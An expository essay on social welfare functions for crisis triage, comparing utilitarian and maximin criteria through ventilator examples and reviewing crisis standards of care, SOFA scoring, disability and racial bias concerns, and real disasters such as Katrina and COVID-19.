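# Social welfare functions for crisis triage: total benefit in emergencies, priority to the worst-off in normal times

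## Triage, social welfare functions and the two criteria

Triage is deciding which patients get which treatment, and in what order, when not all of them can be treated at once. In normal times, hospitals tend to put the sickest patients first. Crisis standards of care, the published rules for disasters that exhaust the usual supplies, direct hospitals to save as many lives as possible. Economists study such choices with a social welfare function, which assigns a single number to each way the members of a group might fare so that a planner can rank decisions. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) asked whether one social welfare function can contain both the ordinary rule and the emergency rule.

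Their first example has one ventilator and two patients. Suppose the ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, from 30% to 60% for the weaker patient and from 50% to 100% for the stronger. Treating the stronger patient gives survival chances of (0.3, 1.0), with the weaker patient's chance listed first. Treating the weaker patient gives (0.6, 0.5). Each list is a utility profile, which records how everyone fares under one decision.

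The utilitarian criterion ranks profiles by their average. Treating the stronger patient gives an average of 0.65 and treating the weaker gives 0.55, so the ventilator goes to the stronger patient. Over a hundred such pairs of patients, that choice would save about 130 people instead of 110. The maximin criterion ranks profiles by the utility of the worst-off person. The lowest chance is 0.3 in the first profile and 0.5 in the second, so the ventilator goes to the weaker patient. (The worst-off person in the second profile is in fact the "stronger" patient, who now has the lower chance of the two.)

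The two criteria conflict here because of the assumption that treatment multiplies survival chances, which gives the larger gain to the patient with the better prospects. If the ventilator added 30 percentage points to either patient's chance, the average chance would be 0.55 whoever received it. If it added more to the weaker patient's chance than to the stronger's, both criteria would favour the weaker patient. The criteria conflict only when the patient with the lower chance also gains less from treatment.

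Each criterion also gives results that are hard to accept in some cases. A utilitarian planner prefers survival chances of (0, 1.0) to (0.49, 0.49), accepting certain death for one patient to raise the average by one percentage point. A maximin planner prefers (0.31, 0.31) to (0.3, 1.0), which takes 69 percentage points from one patient to give the other one point.

Prioritarianism is a milder way of favouring the badly off. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) defines it as ranking profiles by the sum of transformed utilities, where the transformation rises ever more slowly, so that a gain of a given size counts for more the worse off its recipient is. If the transformation is the square root, the total is about 1.55 when the stronger patient gets the ventilator and 1.48 when the weaker patient does, so the stronger patient still gets it. The transformation −1/u, where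 u is a person's utility, gives more priority to the worse off. The totals are then about −4.33 and −3.67, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator.

### What the numbers measure

Utility here means a number that measures how well a person fares, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Economists have not always accepted that such a scale exists. Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of collective choice, worked only with each person's ranking of the options. He proved that no method of combining these rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that in Arrow's framework it is meaningless to claim that one person gains more from a change than another does. Amartya Sen extended the framework in 1970 by replacing the rankings with numerical measures of welfare,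 and Blackorby and Bossert regard richer information of this kind as the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result.

The two criteria require different parts of that information. To apply maximin, the planner must compare levels, judging that one patient is worse off with a chance of 0.3 than the other is with a chance of 0.5. Utilitarianism requires comparing gains, so the planner must know that the stronger patient's 50 points exceed the weaker patient's 30. The economist John Harsanyi thought both kinds of comparison were possible in principle. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) describes a method for making them, which is to imagine living in another person's circumstances with that person's tastes. Harsanyi conceded that the results are often wrong, but added that people make such judgements daily, for instance when they decide which relative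 most needs their time.

A planner who uses survival chances can skip this exercise, since a probability means the same thing for everyone, but survival chances leave out a good deal. Adler and colleagues discuss a case with one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70, either of whom would live ten more healthy years with it. The two have equal claims if the planner counts only years gained. But the younger patient is much worse off over a whole life, with 30 years in all against 80, so a prioritarian who counts whole lives would give that patient the drug. Who counts as worst off therefore depends on what the planner measures, which has to be decided before choosing a criterion.

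A further difficulty is that a survival chance is a forecast, and a patient with a 30% chance will either live or die. Adler and colleagues distinguish prioritarian rules that give extra weight to people with low *expected* well-being, before the event, from rules that give it to people who turn out badly off, after the event. In the two-patient case, if the only possible results are survival and death, and survival is worth the same to both patients, an after-the-event rule adds one fixed value for each survivor and another for each death. It therefore ranks the options by expected number of survivors and always agrees with the utilitarian rule. So the prioritarian case for the weaker patient in this example requires that a low chance of survival is itself a way of being badly off. Echenique and colleagues assume this when they take survival chances as utilities.

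### One formula for both criteria

Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, separate the facts of triage from the ethics. The facts are the budget, the cost of treating each patient, and each patient's utility with and without treatment. Together they determine which utility profiles a hospital can achieve. The ethics is entirely in the social welfare function, which determines which of these profiles is best. If two hospitals face the same facts but make different decisions, it is because they use different social welfare functions.

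Echenique and colleagues write the utilitarian and maximin functions as two cases of one formula. It uses welfare weights: non-negative numbers, adding up to one, that express how much each person's utility counts. For two people with utilities x₁ and x₂, the weighted average is π₁x₁ + π₂x₂, where π₁ and π₂ are the weights. The planner does not settle on one pair of weights but on a set of permitted pairs, Π, and scores each profile by the lowest weighted average that any permitted pair produces:

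W(x₁, x₂) = min { π₁x₁ + π₂x₂ : (π₁, π₂) in Π }

If Π contains only the equal weights (½, ½), the score is the plain average and the criterion is utilitarian. If Π contains every possible pair, the lowest average puts all the weight on the worst-off person, so the score is the minimum and the criterion is maximin. Sets between these extremes give intermediate criteria. The results for the two patients are as follows.

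| Permitted weights on the weaker patient | Score of (0.3, 1.0) | Score of (0.6, 0.5) | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only (utilitarian) | 0.65 | 0.55 | the stronger patient |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.54 | the stronger patient |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | tie |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.52 | the weaker patient |
| 0 to 1 (maximin) | 0.30 | 0.50 | the weaker patient |

In the second row, the weaker patient is worse off in the profile (0.3, 1.0), so the lowest average comes from giving that patient the largest permitted weight, which yields 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.58. In the profile (0.6, 0.5), the stronger patient is worse off and gets the larger weight, so the lowest average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54. The formula uses a symmetric set of weights so that it favours whoever is worse off under the decision in question. A single unequal pair would always favour the same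 patient.

For symmetric ranges like those in the table, the score is also a weighted mean of the average and the minimum, with the minimum's weight equal to the width of the range. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 has width 0.2, so the score is again 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.58.

When everyone has the same utility, every weighted average equals that utility. A score of 0.58 for (0.3, 1.0) therefore means that the planner finds this profile exactly as good as one in which both patients have a chance of 0.58. The average chance in the unequal profile is 0.65, so the planner would give up 0.07 of average chance to make the patients equal. With weights from 0.2 to 0.8, the planner would give up 0.21. Economists call this willingness inequality aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* credits Serge-Christophe Kolm with the method of measuring it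 by an equally good equal distribution, and Anthony Atkinson and Sen with popularising the method. Adding weights to the set never reduces inequality aversion, because the minimum over a larger set can only stay the same or fall.

### Maximin and Rawls

Economists, including Echenique and colleagues, often call the maximin criterion Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, but the label is loose. The principles in Rawls (1971), *A Theory of Justice*, are for "the basic structure of society", which means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the political constitution, the economic system and the family. One of these principles, the difference principle, requires economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. It measures advantage in primary goods such as income, wealth and powers of office, not in utilities. Distributing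 survival chances on a hospital ward is a very different problem. The equity principle also does not rest on pessimism about risk. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguished it from the rule, also named maximin, that a person facing uncertainty should prepare for the worst outcome.

Harsanyi applied the difference principle to a case in which two patients are critically ill with pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle requires giving the dose to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, whereas by utilitarian ethics and common sense it should go to the patient it would restore to health. Rawls replied, in a passage Harsanyi quotes, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does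 not apply to doctors' decisions about how to treat patients.

Harsanyi thought this reply inept, because the same question arises for a whole country when it decides whether scarce medical staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He thought it would be strange if basic morality changed once the number of people passed some threshold. His argument counts against a limit based on size alone, but it does less to show that a principle about lifetime shares of income and office should also rank survival chances. In work on triage, then, maximin has to be defended on its own merits as a formula, without relying on Rawls's authority. Harsanyi's example is a problem for maximin there too, because the doctor is only one dose short, not in a disaster, and giving the dose to the sicker patient already looks wrong to many people.

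### Why a fixed criterion cannot follow the guidance

Medical guidance nonetheless seems to use each criterion at a different time. Echenique and colleagues open with advice for the aftermath of a nuclear detonation, when hospitals would switch from treating the "sickest first" to starting with those "most likely to survive". For the two patients above, that would mean choosing the weaker one in normal times and the stronger one in a crisis.

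Some of this change can happen without a change of criterion. Suppose a second ventilator will be free tomorrow, and the stronger patient can wait for it without harm but the weaker cannot. Treating the weaker patient first leads to (0.6, 1.0), and treating the stronger first leads to (0.3, 1.0). Treating the weaker patient first therefore gives both a higher average and a higher minimum. A hospital with adequate supplies can treat the sickest first for purely utilitarian reasons, so we cannot tell which criterion it uses from its order of treatment.

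The puzzle arises when the criteria conflict. Suppose that a disaster halves every survival chance, leaving a choice between (0.15, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.25). The averages are 0.325 and 0.275, so the utilitarian still treats the stronger patient. The minimums are 0.15 and 0.25, so the maximin planner still treats the weaker. With weights from 0.2 to 0.8, the scores are 0.22 and 0.26, half their earlier values, and the weaker patient wins again. The same holds for any fixed set of weights, because halving both profiles halves both scores without changing their order. A planner therefore cannot use one fixed set of weights to protect the weaker patient when chances are high and to maximise survivors when the same chances have all shrunk in proportion.

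Echenique and colleagues use a single function whose weights vary with society's welfare. A planner who instead switched between two criteria when someone declared an emergency would have to justify the point of the switch separately. Echenique and colleagues support their function with an axiomatic characterisation, a proof that a ranking obeys a stated list of principles if and only if it has a particular mathematical form.

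## What crisis standards of care say, and what happened when they were used

The idea that hospitals put the sickest patients first in normal times comes mainly from emergency departments. A triage officer there spends a few minutes with each arriving patient and assigns one of usually five levels of urgency, each with a maximum waiting time. In the Manchester system, which hospitals in England and Scotland use, patients at the top level should see a clinician at once, and those at the next four levels within ten minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours. *Emergency department triage* (Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier, 2011) compares this system with similar Australian and Canadian scales.

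These scales set the order of treatment and normally don't deny anyone treatment. A patient with a sprained ankle loses an afternoon by waiting, but a patient with a severe haemorrhage could die. Treating the haemorrhage first satisfies both criteria, as in the earlier case of a second ventilator due tomorrow, so emergency departments give little evidence about which criterion hospitals follow.

Transplantation is a better test, because a patient who does not get an organ may die waiting. American rules rank liver candidates largely by the MELD score, which uses blood tests to estimate the risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The candidate at highest risk comes first. But Cohen and Katchmar (2021), in a commentary on rationing, point out that transplant centres also consider potential benefit, tissue compatibility and predicted survival. So even in normal times, doctors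 who allocate organs do not favour the worst-off patient regardless of how much that patient would benefit.

### From conventional care to crisis care

The American framework for disasters dates from the Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care Guidance* (2009), which a committee wrote for the federal health department during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. The committee defined crisis standards as a substantial change in usual health-care operations and in the level of care hospitals can deliver, made necessary by a pandemic, earthquake or similar disaster. State governments formally declare the change, and the declaration gives doctors and nurses legal powers and protections while they ration care.

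Hospitals move to crisis care in stages. At conventional capacity, they use their normal space, staff and supplies. At contingency capacity, they change their daily practices but still provide functionally equivalent care. At crisis capacity, they can no longer meet the usual standards, so they provide the best care they can in the circumstances. To save oxygen, for example, staff first turn each patient's flow down to the minimum required. At the contingency stage, they give oxygen only to patients whose blood saturation falls below 90%, and at the crisis stage only to those in respiratory failure. The committee listed ventilator reallocation to patients with the best chance of a good outcome only under the crisis stage. The same event can leave a major trauma centre providing conventional care and a small rural hospital providing crisis care.

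Before rationing formally, hospitals must use all their surge capacity, conserve and reuse what they can, ask regional and state officials for more, and establish that they cannot transfer patients or import supplies in time. The committee suggested warning signs such as fewer than 5% of beds or ventilators free, emergency department waits of more than twelve hours, or more than 10% of staff ill. It stressed that these numbers were only examples and that it had found no evidence that any particular indicator predicted the need to intervene. Some panellists at its workshop thought that one hospital turning ambulances away should count as a warning, but others replied that several hospitals in their communities did so routinely.

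Most of these signs concern supplies, staff and demand, and none measures patients' overall welfare. A planner using the function that Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez propose would respond to welfare itself. Shortages and low welfare usually occur together, since patients have worse prospects in a hospital without enough ventilators. But very sick patients in a full intensive care unit have low survival chances even when each has a ventilator and there is no shortage.

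The committee wrote that "it is the situation that changes during disasters, not ethical standards per se". In its view, clinicians always owe their patients the best care they can reasonably provide, and under catastrophic scarcity they may treat those most likely to benefit first. A single social welfare function covering both normal times and disasters could formalize this view. So could a fixed utilitarian criterion applied to changed facts, so the committee's statement does not show that the weights have to vary.

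### What the crisis rules maximise

The stated goal of the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) is to save the most lives in an influenza pandemic. Other states followed the 2007 draft. A triage officer or committee with no direct contact with the patients sorts them into four colour groups. Red patients, who are likely to recover with a ventilator and unlikely to recover without one, come first. Yellow patients, whose prospects are uncertain, get any ventilators that remain. Blue patients will probably die even with a ventilator and green patients do not need one, so neither group receives one while supplies are short.

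This order ranks patients by how much they would gain from a ventilator, as the utilitarian criterion does. Blue patients are the worst off and green patients the best off, but neither group would gain much. *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), from the University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group, openly states the same principle, that allocation should depend on how much a resource would improve a patient's predicted survival.

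In the two-patient example, the patient who went without the ventilator still had a 30% or 50% chance of survival. In practice, a patient who needs a ventilator will very probably die without one. Suppose that two patients have chances of 40% and 80% with a ventilator and none without. The options are then (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.8). The lowest chance is zero either way, so maximin favours neither patient, and a planner who breaks the tie by looking at the better-off patient picks the one with the 80% chance. That choice is consistent with both maximin and total benefit. The two can conflict only if the patient who goes without still has some chance, for instance with oxygen from a mask.

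New York's ventilator guidelines consider only whether a patient will survive the present illness. Han and Koch (2020) explain in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that the Task Force made this explicit in 2015 because judgements about long-term survival are open to personal bias and to opinions about quality of life. The Task Force also shortened the list of conditions that exclude a patient from a ventilator. For example, it removed kidney dialysis, which was on the 2007 list, because dialysis does not predict death in the short term.

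Italian doctors received different advice. On 6 March 2020 SIAARTI, the national society for anaesthesia and intensive care, issued recommendations for hospitals facing a surge of COVID-19 patients. According to *The Italian document*, a later statement on the same problem, the society recommended giving priority first to patients most likely to survive and then to those with the most years of life to save. Doctors were to judge by age, other illnesses and functional status. *When Outcomes Diverge* quotes a passage in which the society added that hospitals might ultimately need to set an age limit for intensive care.

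The society also considered how long a patient would need a bed. *Clinical ethics recommendations for the allocation of intensive care treatments* notes that frail elderly patients with severe illnesses may need a longer course of treatment. Suppose that one such patient has a 50% chance of survival after twenty days in intensive care, while others have the same chance after ten. Over those twenty days, the bed would save half a life on average if it went to the first patient, and one life if it went to two of the others in turn.

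The Californian working group refused to count years of life, quality of life or social value. Its members give the example of a 20-year-old who has a 20% chance of survival on a ventilator and a 55-year-old who has a 50% chance. If people live to 75 on average, the expected gains are 0.2 × 55 = 11 years and 0.5 × 20 = 10 years. A doctor would treat the younger patient to maximise years of life, but the older one to maximise lives saved. The group never decided which choice was ethically right. Partway through its deliberations it received advice that priority by age was probably illegal discrimination, and it left age out.

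All three bodies told doctors to maximise a total, but they disagreed about what it should include. Calling crisis rules "utilitarian" therefore doesn't specify what doctors should add up.

### From an organ-failure score to a ventilator

The New York and Californian protocols use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to estimate survival. It scores each of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 24. An invented patient with pneumonia might score as follows.

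| Organ system | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen breathed in: 150 | 3 |
| Blood clotting | 120,000 platelets per microlitre | 1 |
| Liver | bilirubin of 1.0 mg/dL | 0 |
| Circulation | mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg, without drugs to raise it | 1 |
| Brain | 14 out of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale | 1 |
| Kidneys | creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL | 2 |
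| **Total** | | **8** |

In New York, the patient's doctor first checks for a condition that will cause death almost immediately even with aggressive treatment, such as burns that fewer than one in ten patients survive. This patient has none. The triage officer then assigns a colour based on the score. The red group's cutoff is 7, scores from 8 to 11 are yellow, and anything higher is blue. This patient is yellow and waits until every red patient has a ventilator.

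The same patient would fare better in California. The working group there converts SOFA scores into one to four points, and a score from 6 to 9 counts as two. It adds two points for a major chronic illness that lowers the chance of surviving a critical one, and four for an illness that typically leaves a year or less to live. Patients with one to three points form the top group, those with four to six the middle group and those with seven or eight the lowest. Our patient has no chronic illness, so has two points and is in the top group. Symptomatic heart failure would add two points and move the patient to the middle group. The University of Pittsburgh (2020) published a similar scale from one to eight, which combines the chance of leaving hospital alive with a separate mark for severely limited life expectancy.

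Suppose two adults in the top group, with SOFA scores of 5 and 6, need the last ventilator. Under both states' rules, the triage officer holds a lottery rather than picking the patient with the lower score, because a one-point difference is too weak a predictor of who will survive. New York's guidelines let a child take precedence over an adult in the same colour group, whether the officer is assigning a free ventilator or withdrawing one from a patient, but they reject advanced age as a criterion. The Californian group considered using age to break ties and decided against it.

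Patients receive ventilators on a trial basis. In New York, doctors recalculate the score after 48 and 120 hours and then every 48 hours, and the patient must be improving to keep the ventilator. If a red patient is waiting, the triage officer can withdraw a ventilator from a blue patient who fails the assessment, or from a yellow one if no blue patient has a ventilator. Red patients never lose theirs to someone who is waiting. California reassesses patients every 72 hours.

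### Principles that the short summary leaves out

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, in *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009), sorted proposals for allocating scarce treatment into four families: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, maximising total benefits, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. The summary "utilitarian in a crisis, worst-off first otherwise" uses two of the four. Hospitals also use the other two, and they favour the worst-off in crises as well as in normal times.

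Equal treatment includes lotteries and the rule of first come, first served. In an ordinary intensive care unit, doctors seldom rank patients. They give a ventilator to anyone who needs one, and if the unit fills up, patients who arrived earlier generally keep their places. "Sickest first" is therefore a poor description of how doctors ordinarily allocate ventilators. New York and California both rejected first come, first served as the main rule for a crisis, so their crisis rules mostly replace that practice for ventilators.

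The lotteries are compatible with maximising lives saved if the patients have equal chances of survival, because the expected number of survivors is the same whoever wins. They save fewer lives on average when a group is so broad that its patients' chances differ. If two red patients have chances of 80% and 60%, a lottery between them saves 0.7 lives on average, while choosing the patient with the better chance would save 0.8.

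In Persad and colleagues' scheme, priority for children is a way of favouring the worst-off, because a person who dies young has had the least life. The New York Task Force instead cited a strong preference in society for saving children. Even in an emergency, the rule gives some priority to people who would be worst off over a whole life. It applies only when patients' medical prospects are equal, so it does not reduce the expected number of lives saved.

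The two states disagree about giving priority for social usefulness. The New York Task Force refused priority to health workers, partly because a worker sick enough to need a ventilator is unlikely to return to duty soon and partly because people would see favouritism. The Californian group exempts critical workers, including police officers and firefighters, from triage for 72 hours and then subtracts four points from their score. A firefighter with six points would move from the middle priority group to the top one. The Californian group mainly argues that a policy of saving these workers also saves the people they go on to help. This is still an argument from total benefit, applied to people outside the hospital. The group also subtracts four points for patients at least 24 weeks pregnant.

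Public bodies have also rejected the utilitarian label. The Californian group quotes federal guidance from the Centers for Disease Control, which calls the classic utilitarian approach "not a morally adequate platform for pandemic influenza planning". The guidance advised judging policies mainly by their consequences, within limits set by respect for persons, avoidance of harm and justice. Under guidance from the Veterans Health Administration, hospitals must also provide for patients they do not expect to survive, whereas a planner who counted only survivors would have no reason to spend staff time comforting the dying.

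### Disabled patients and existing disadvantage

Some limits restrict what a hospital may count toward the total benefit. Economists often measure health in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. On the standard scales, saving a sighted patient yields more of these years than saving a blind patient with the same life expectancy. The Californian group therefore forbids comparing quality of life between patients. At most, a triage team may ask how far treatment would return a patient to their own earlier state.

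Taking ventilators from people who live permanently on them would increase the supply, but the New York Task Force ruled this out because it would probably kill stable patients and would rest on judgements about the quality of their lives. If these people go to a hospital for acute treatment, however, they enter triage like anyone else. Han and Koch concede that this may deter them from seeking care. The Task Force accepted that risk in order to apply the same rule to everyone at the hospital.

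Other states excluded disabled people more directly. During a state emergency, Tennessee's 2016 guidance barred hospitals from admitting some people with spinal muscular atrophy who needed help with daily activities. In April 2020, Disability Rights New York filed a federal complaint about New York's guidelines. Nine days later, the New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) wrote to the federal health department about the complaint.

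A score can also disadvantage disabled patients without mentioning disability. SOFA includes the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to four points for opening the eyes, five for speech and six for movement. A fully alert person who has never been able to speak could get 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 instead of 15, which adds two points to the SOFA score. If that person's SOFA score would otherwise be 6, it would rise to 8, and they would drop from red to yellow in New York. The extra points would have nothing to do with the chance of surviving pneumonia. Correcting the score would therefore help the disabled patient and also serve the aim of saving the most lives.

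American law limits what states may put in their crisis standards. The Institute of Medicine noted that federal bans on discrimination by race, age and disability apply to health services during emergencies, and that some protections from liability do not cover discriminatory acts. In May 2024 the federal health department issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The rule forbids hospitals to deny or limit treatment because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less, or to deny care using measures that discount the value of extending a life because of disability. A hospital therefore cannot lawfully ration by quality-adjusted life years in their usual form, even if a planner considers them the best measure of total benefit.

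Poverty and racial disadvantage raise a different problem, because they can actually lower a patient's chance of survival. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021), Lee Biddison, who helped write Maryland's framework, compared this to double jeopardy, because people with poor access to care develop more complications and triage then penalises them for it. Here, saving the most lives does conflict with not adding to existing inequality.

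Maryland responded by giving several chronic illnesses the same weight as one, and by ignoring the difference between mild and moderate illness. The Californian group adopted the first measure but declined to give disadvantaged patients any further priority. Its members argued that they had no public mandate to decide how unjust society was, or how many points would correct for that injustice. Some also thought saving the most lives mattered more. The group acknowledged that no available choice was satisfying.

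### Disasters before the pandemic

Doctors at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans had to decide whom to evacuate first without an agreed protocol. After Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, floodwater surrounded the hospital and its power failed. The journalist Sheri Fink recounts in *Five Days at Memorial* (2013) that staff divided the patients into three groups. Those who could walk or sit up were to leave first. The sickest patients and those with do-not-resuscitate orders were to leave last. Workers later removed 45 bodies from the building. The state arrested a doctor and two nurses on suspicion of hastening some deaths with injected drugs, and a grand jury declined to indict the doctor.

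The order of evacuation served neither criterion well. It put the worst-off last, and many of the patients it put first could have waited safely, so they gained least from leaving early. Using do-not-resuscitate orders was a separate mistake. Such an order records that a patient does not want resuscitation if their heart stops, and is weak evidence of whether the patient would survive a journey. Both the Institute of Medicine and the New York Task Force later rejected it as a criterion.

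Speakers at the National Academies workshop described other cases. After the 2004 tsunami, the American hospital ship *Mercy* was stationed off Indonesia with room for 900 patients, but it never had more than about 50 on board. The physician Matthew Wynia, who worked on the ship, eventually learned that the triage officer on shore was following an unwritten rule that nobody was to die on the ship. The rule maximised the share of admitted patients who survived, but it meant that fewer lives were saved.

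In Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, a field hospital short of oxygen reserved it for surgery. Staff planned to wean a woman with a chronic illness off her supply. According to Fink, who was present, nobody told the woman or weaned her, and staff moved her to another site with no oxygen. She went into respiratory crisis, but the next hospital treated her and she lived for several more months. At Bellevue Hospital in New York during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, an intensive care unit that expected to lose power had six working outlets for 50 patients. Staff used crisis standards to draw up a defensible order of priority, but the head nurse told Fink they had no guidance on how to tell the families of patients who were not on the list.

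None of these cases measures how many lives a protocol saves. The nearest evidence at the workshop was a 2011 modelling study by Casagrande and colleagues of surgery in the 48 hours after a nuclear detonation. In poorly resourced settings, more simulated patients survived when surgeons treated moderate life-threatening injuries before severe ones. This agrees with the nuclear guidance that Echenique and colleagues start from, although a simulation cannot show whether surgeons could follow the rule in those conditions.

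### Crisis standards during COVID-19

Lombardy was the first Western region where COVID-19 exhausted intensive care. Italy began the pandemic with 5,179 intensive care beds, or 8.8 per 100,000 people, according to *The Italian document*. *When Outcomes Diverge* reports that at the peak, about 1,500 patients in Lombardy needed mechanical ventilation, and the need for beds exceeded supply by at least 50%. Doctors usually used ordinary wards for patients who needed milder breathing support. This freed intensive care beds without making doctors choose between two patients for one ventilator, much as the Institute of Medicine recommends for its contingency stage.

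Cohen and Katchmar found that only two US states, Arizona and New Mexico, implemented crisis standards at the start of the pandemic. During the Delta wave of 2021, Idaho declared a statewide shortage of hospital resources, which allowed hospitals to ration care. Intensive care units in Alaska and Montana were running well above capacity at the time, and hospitals in Oregon postponed treatments and operations. Only 29 states had published crisis standards, and these differed widely in method and in how much they left to hospitals. In the other 21, hospitals and clinicians had to decide for themselves.

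New York had one of the best-known protocols but did not use it. The 2015 guidelines were voluntary, and the Task Force had asked for a law to protect doctors from lawsuits if they followed the guidelines. In the first wave, state officials told Gotham Gazette that a council led by two hospital executives would decide how to allocate ventilators if necessary, and that its immediate concern was to expand capacity. Cohen and Katchmar write that physicians in New York and elsewhere "struggled mightily" without crisis standards in force.

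The American experience is therefore better evidence of when governments are willing to declare a crisis than of what happens once triage officers apply a scoring system. A declaration permits rationing, but it doesn't show how many patients went without a ventilator or whether more survived than would have under another rule. Strain also varied from hospital to hospital, and doctors under severe pressure could be making crisis decisions while the ordinary standard was still officially in force.

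### How well the scores predict death

A rule that gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive works only if doctors can identify them. John Hick, an emergency physician, said at the National Academies workshop that researchers designed SOFA to classify groups of patients by risk. He warned against using it to choose between a patient who has a resource and another who needs it.

*Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score* (Raschke et al., 2021) tested the score on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed mechanical ventilation. It measured how often a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. A perfect predictor would get 1 and a coin toss 0.5. SOFA got 0.59, and age alone got 0.66. In this group, a triage officer using SOFA would have done only slightly better than a lottery. Age would have served the aim of saving lives somewhat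 better, but the rules in New York and California forbid its use as a main criterion. The result applies to patients who all had the same disease and were already sick enough to need a ventilator, so they are harder to tell apart than a mixed group of emergency patients.

The trial periods may also have been too short. Fink told the workshop that studies of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic later found that patients needed longer on a ventilator to improve than the standard trial allowed. A hospital that withdrew ventilators on schedule could therefore have lost patients who would have recovered. Reallocating a ventilator from one of them would have saved more lives only if the next patient, whose response to treatment was unknown, had a better chance of recovery. Only a few small studies had examined what would have happened to patients under the proposed rules.

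Survival predictions can be biased against one group. Ashana and colleagues, in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (2021), compared predicted with actual deaths among tens of thousands of patients at 27 American hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. A triage officer who relied on it would sometimes have passed over a Black patient for a white patient with a worse chance of survival. Unlike the disadvantage that Biddison described, this one comes from mispredicting survival, so correcting it would save more lives and treat patients more fairly.

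## A criterion that depends on the welfare it produces

Crisis standards take effect when officials decide that a disaster has overwhelmed the hospitals. A planner who wants one social welfare function for both ordinary and crisis care must also decide what should shift the welfare weights from maximin toward utilitarianism. Echenique and colleagues call this factor the context. They argue that inequality is acceptable when survival requires it but not in times of abundance, so the weights should depend on how well society is doing. They measure this by aggregate welfare, the number that the function assigns to a profile. The function is therefore circular, because the planner needs the weights to calculate welfare and needs welfare to choose the weights. Several other contexts would avoid this circularity.

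### Other candidates for the context

The planner could use maximin on ordinary days and the utilitarian criterion during a declared emergency. Echenique and colleagues object that this needs a further theory to explain which situations to distinguish and why each should have its own criterion.

Scores also become hard to compare between normal times and emergencies. Survival chances of (0.3, 1.0) score 0.3 in normal times and 0.65 in an emergency, so a governor could more than double measured welfare just by declaring an emergency. The planner could refuse to make such comparisons, but then could not use the scores to decide how much to spend on preventing emergencies.

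In a variant, the planner would measure welfare before treating anyone. Both options in the example start from chances of (0.3, 0.5), so the planner would apply the same weights to both. But the ranking of two outcomes would then depend on how the patients were doing beforehand, whereas a social welfare function ranks outcomes only by the utilities in them.

At the opposite extreme, the planner could pick a separate set of weights for every utility profile. Equal weights for (0.3, 1.0) and maximin weights for (0.6, 0.5) give scores of 0.65 and 0.5, which favours the stronger patient. Swapping the weights gives 0.3 and 0.55, which favours the weaker one. The planner could therefore defend either decision, and Echenique and colleagues reject the approach because it barely constrains how the criterion changes.

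The planner could also let the weights depend on a single statistic, such as average utility. The average is 0.5 when two patients each have an even chance of survival, and also when one is certain to live and the other is certain to die, so the planner would use the same weights in both cases. Echenique and colleagues argue that a statistic may discard important information, and that the choice of statistic needs its own ethical defence.

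Choosing the criterion by the average can also make the planner count an improvement as a loss. Suppose the planner applies maximin when the average is at least 0.6 and the utilitarian criterion when it is lower. The profile (0.3, 0.89) scores 0.595, its average. If the stronger patient's chance rises to 0.91, the average becomes 0.605, the planner switches to maximin, and the score drops to 0.3. The same problem can arise when the weights change gradually. If the weight on the minimum equals the average and the remaining weight is on the average, three patients with chances of (0.1, 0.5, 1.0) score 0.30, but raising the second patient's chance to 1.0 lowers the score to 0.28.

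### Why a simple switch fails

Suppose instead that aggregate welfare determines whether there is a crisis, with the threshold at 0.6. The planner is utilitarian below the threshold and applies maximin at or above it.

A utilitarian planner treats the stronger patient, which gives an average welfare of 0.65. That level is not a crisis, so the planner should have applied maximin. Under maximin, the planner treats the weaker patient, which gives a minimum welfare of 0.5. That level is a crisis, so the planner should have been utilitarian. Each criterion leads to a welfare level at which the other applies, so a planner who kept correcting the choice would alternate between the two patients indefinitely.

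Scoring each profile separately shows where the rule fails. The profile (0.6, 0.5) has an average of 0.55, which is below the line, so the utilitarian criterion applies and the score is 0.55. The profile (0.3, 1.0) has no score, because its average of 0.65 would require maximin, but its minimum of 0.3 would require the utilitarian criterion. The same is true of every profile whose minimum is below the line and whose average is on or above it.

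The planner could patch the rule by giving all such profiles a score of exactly 0.6. But (0.3, 0.95) and (0.4, 1.0) would then count as equally good, even though both patients have better chances in the second.

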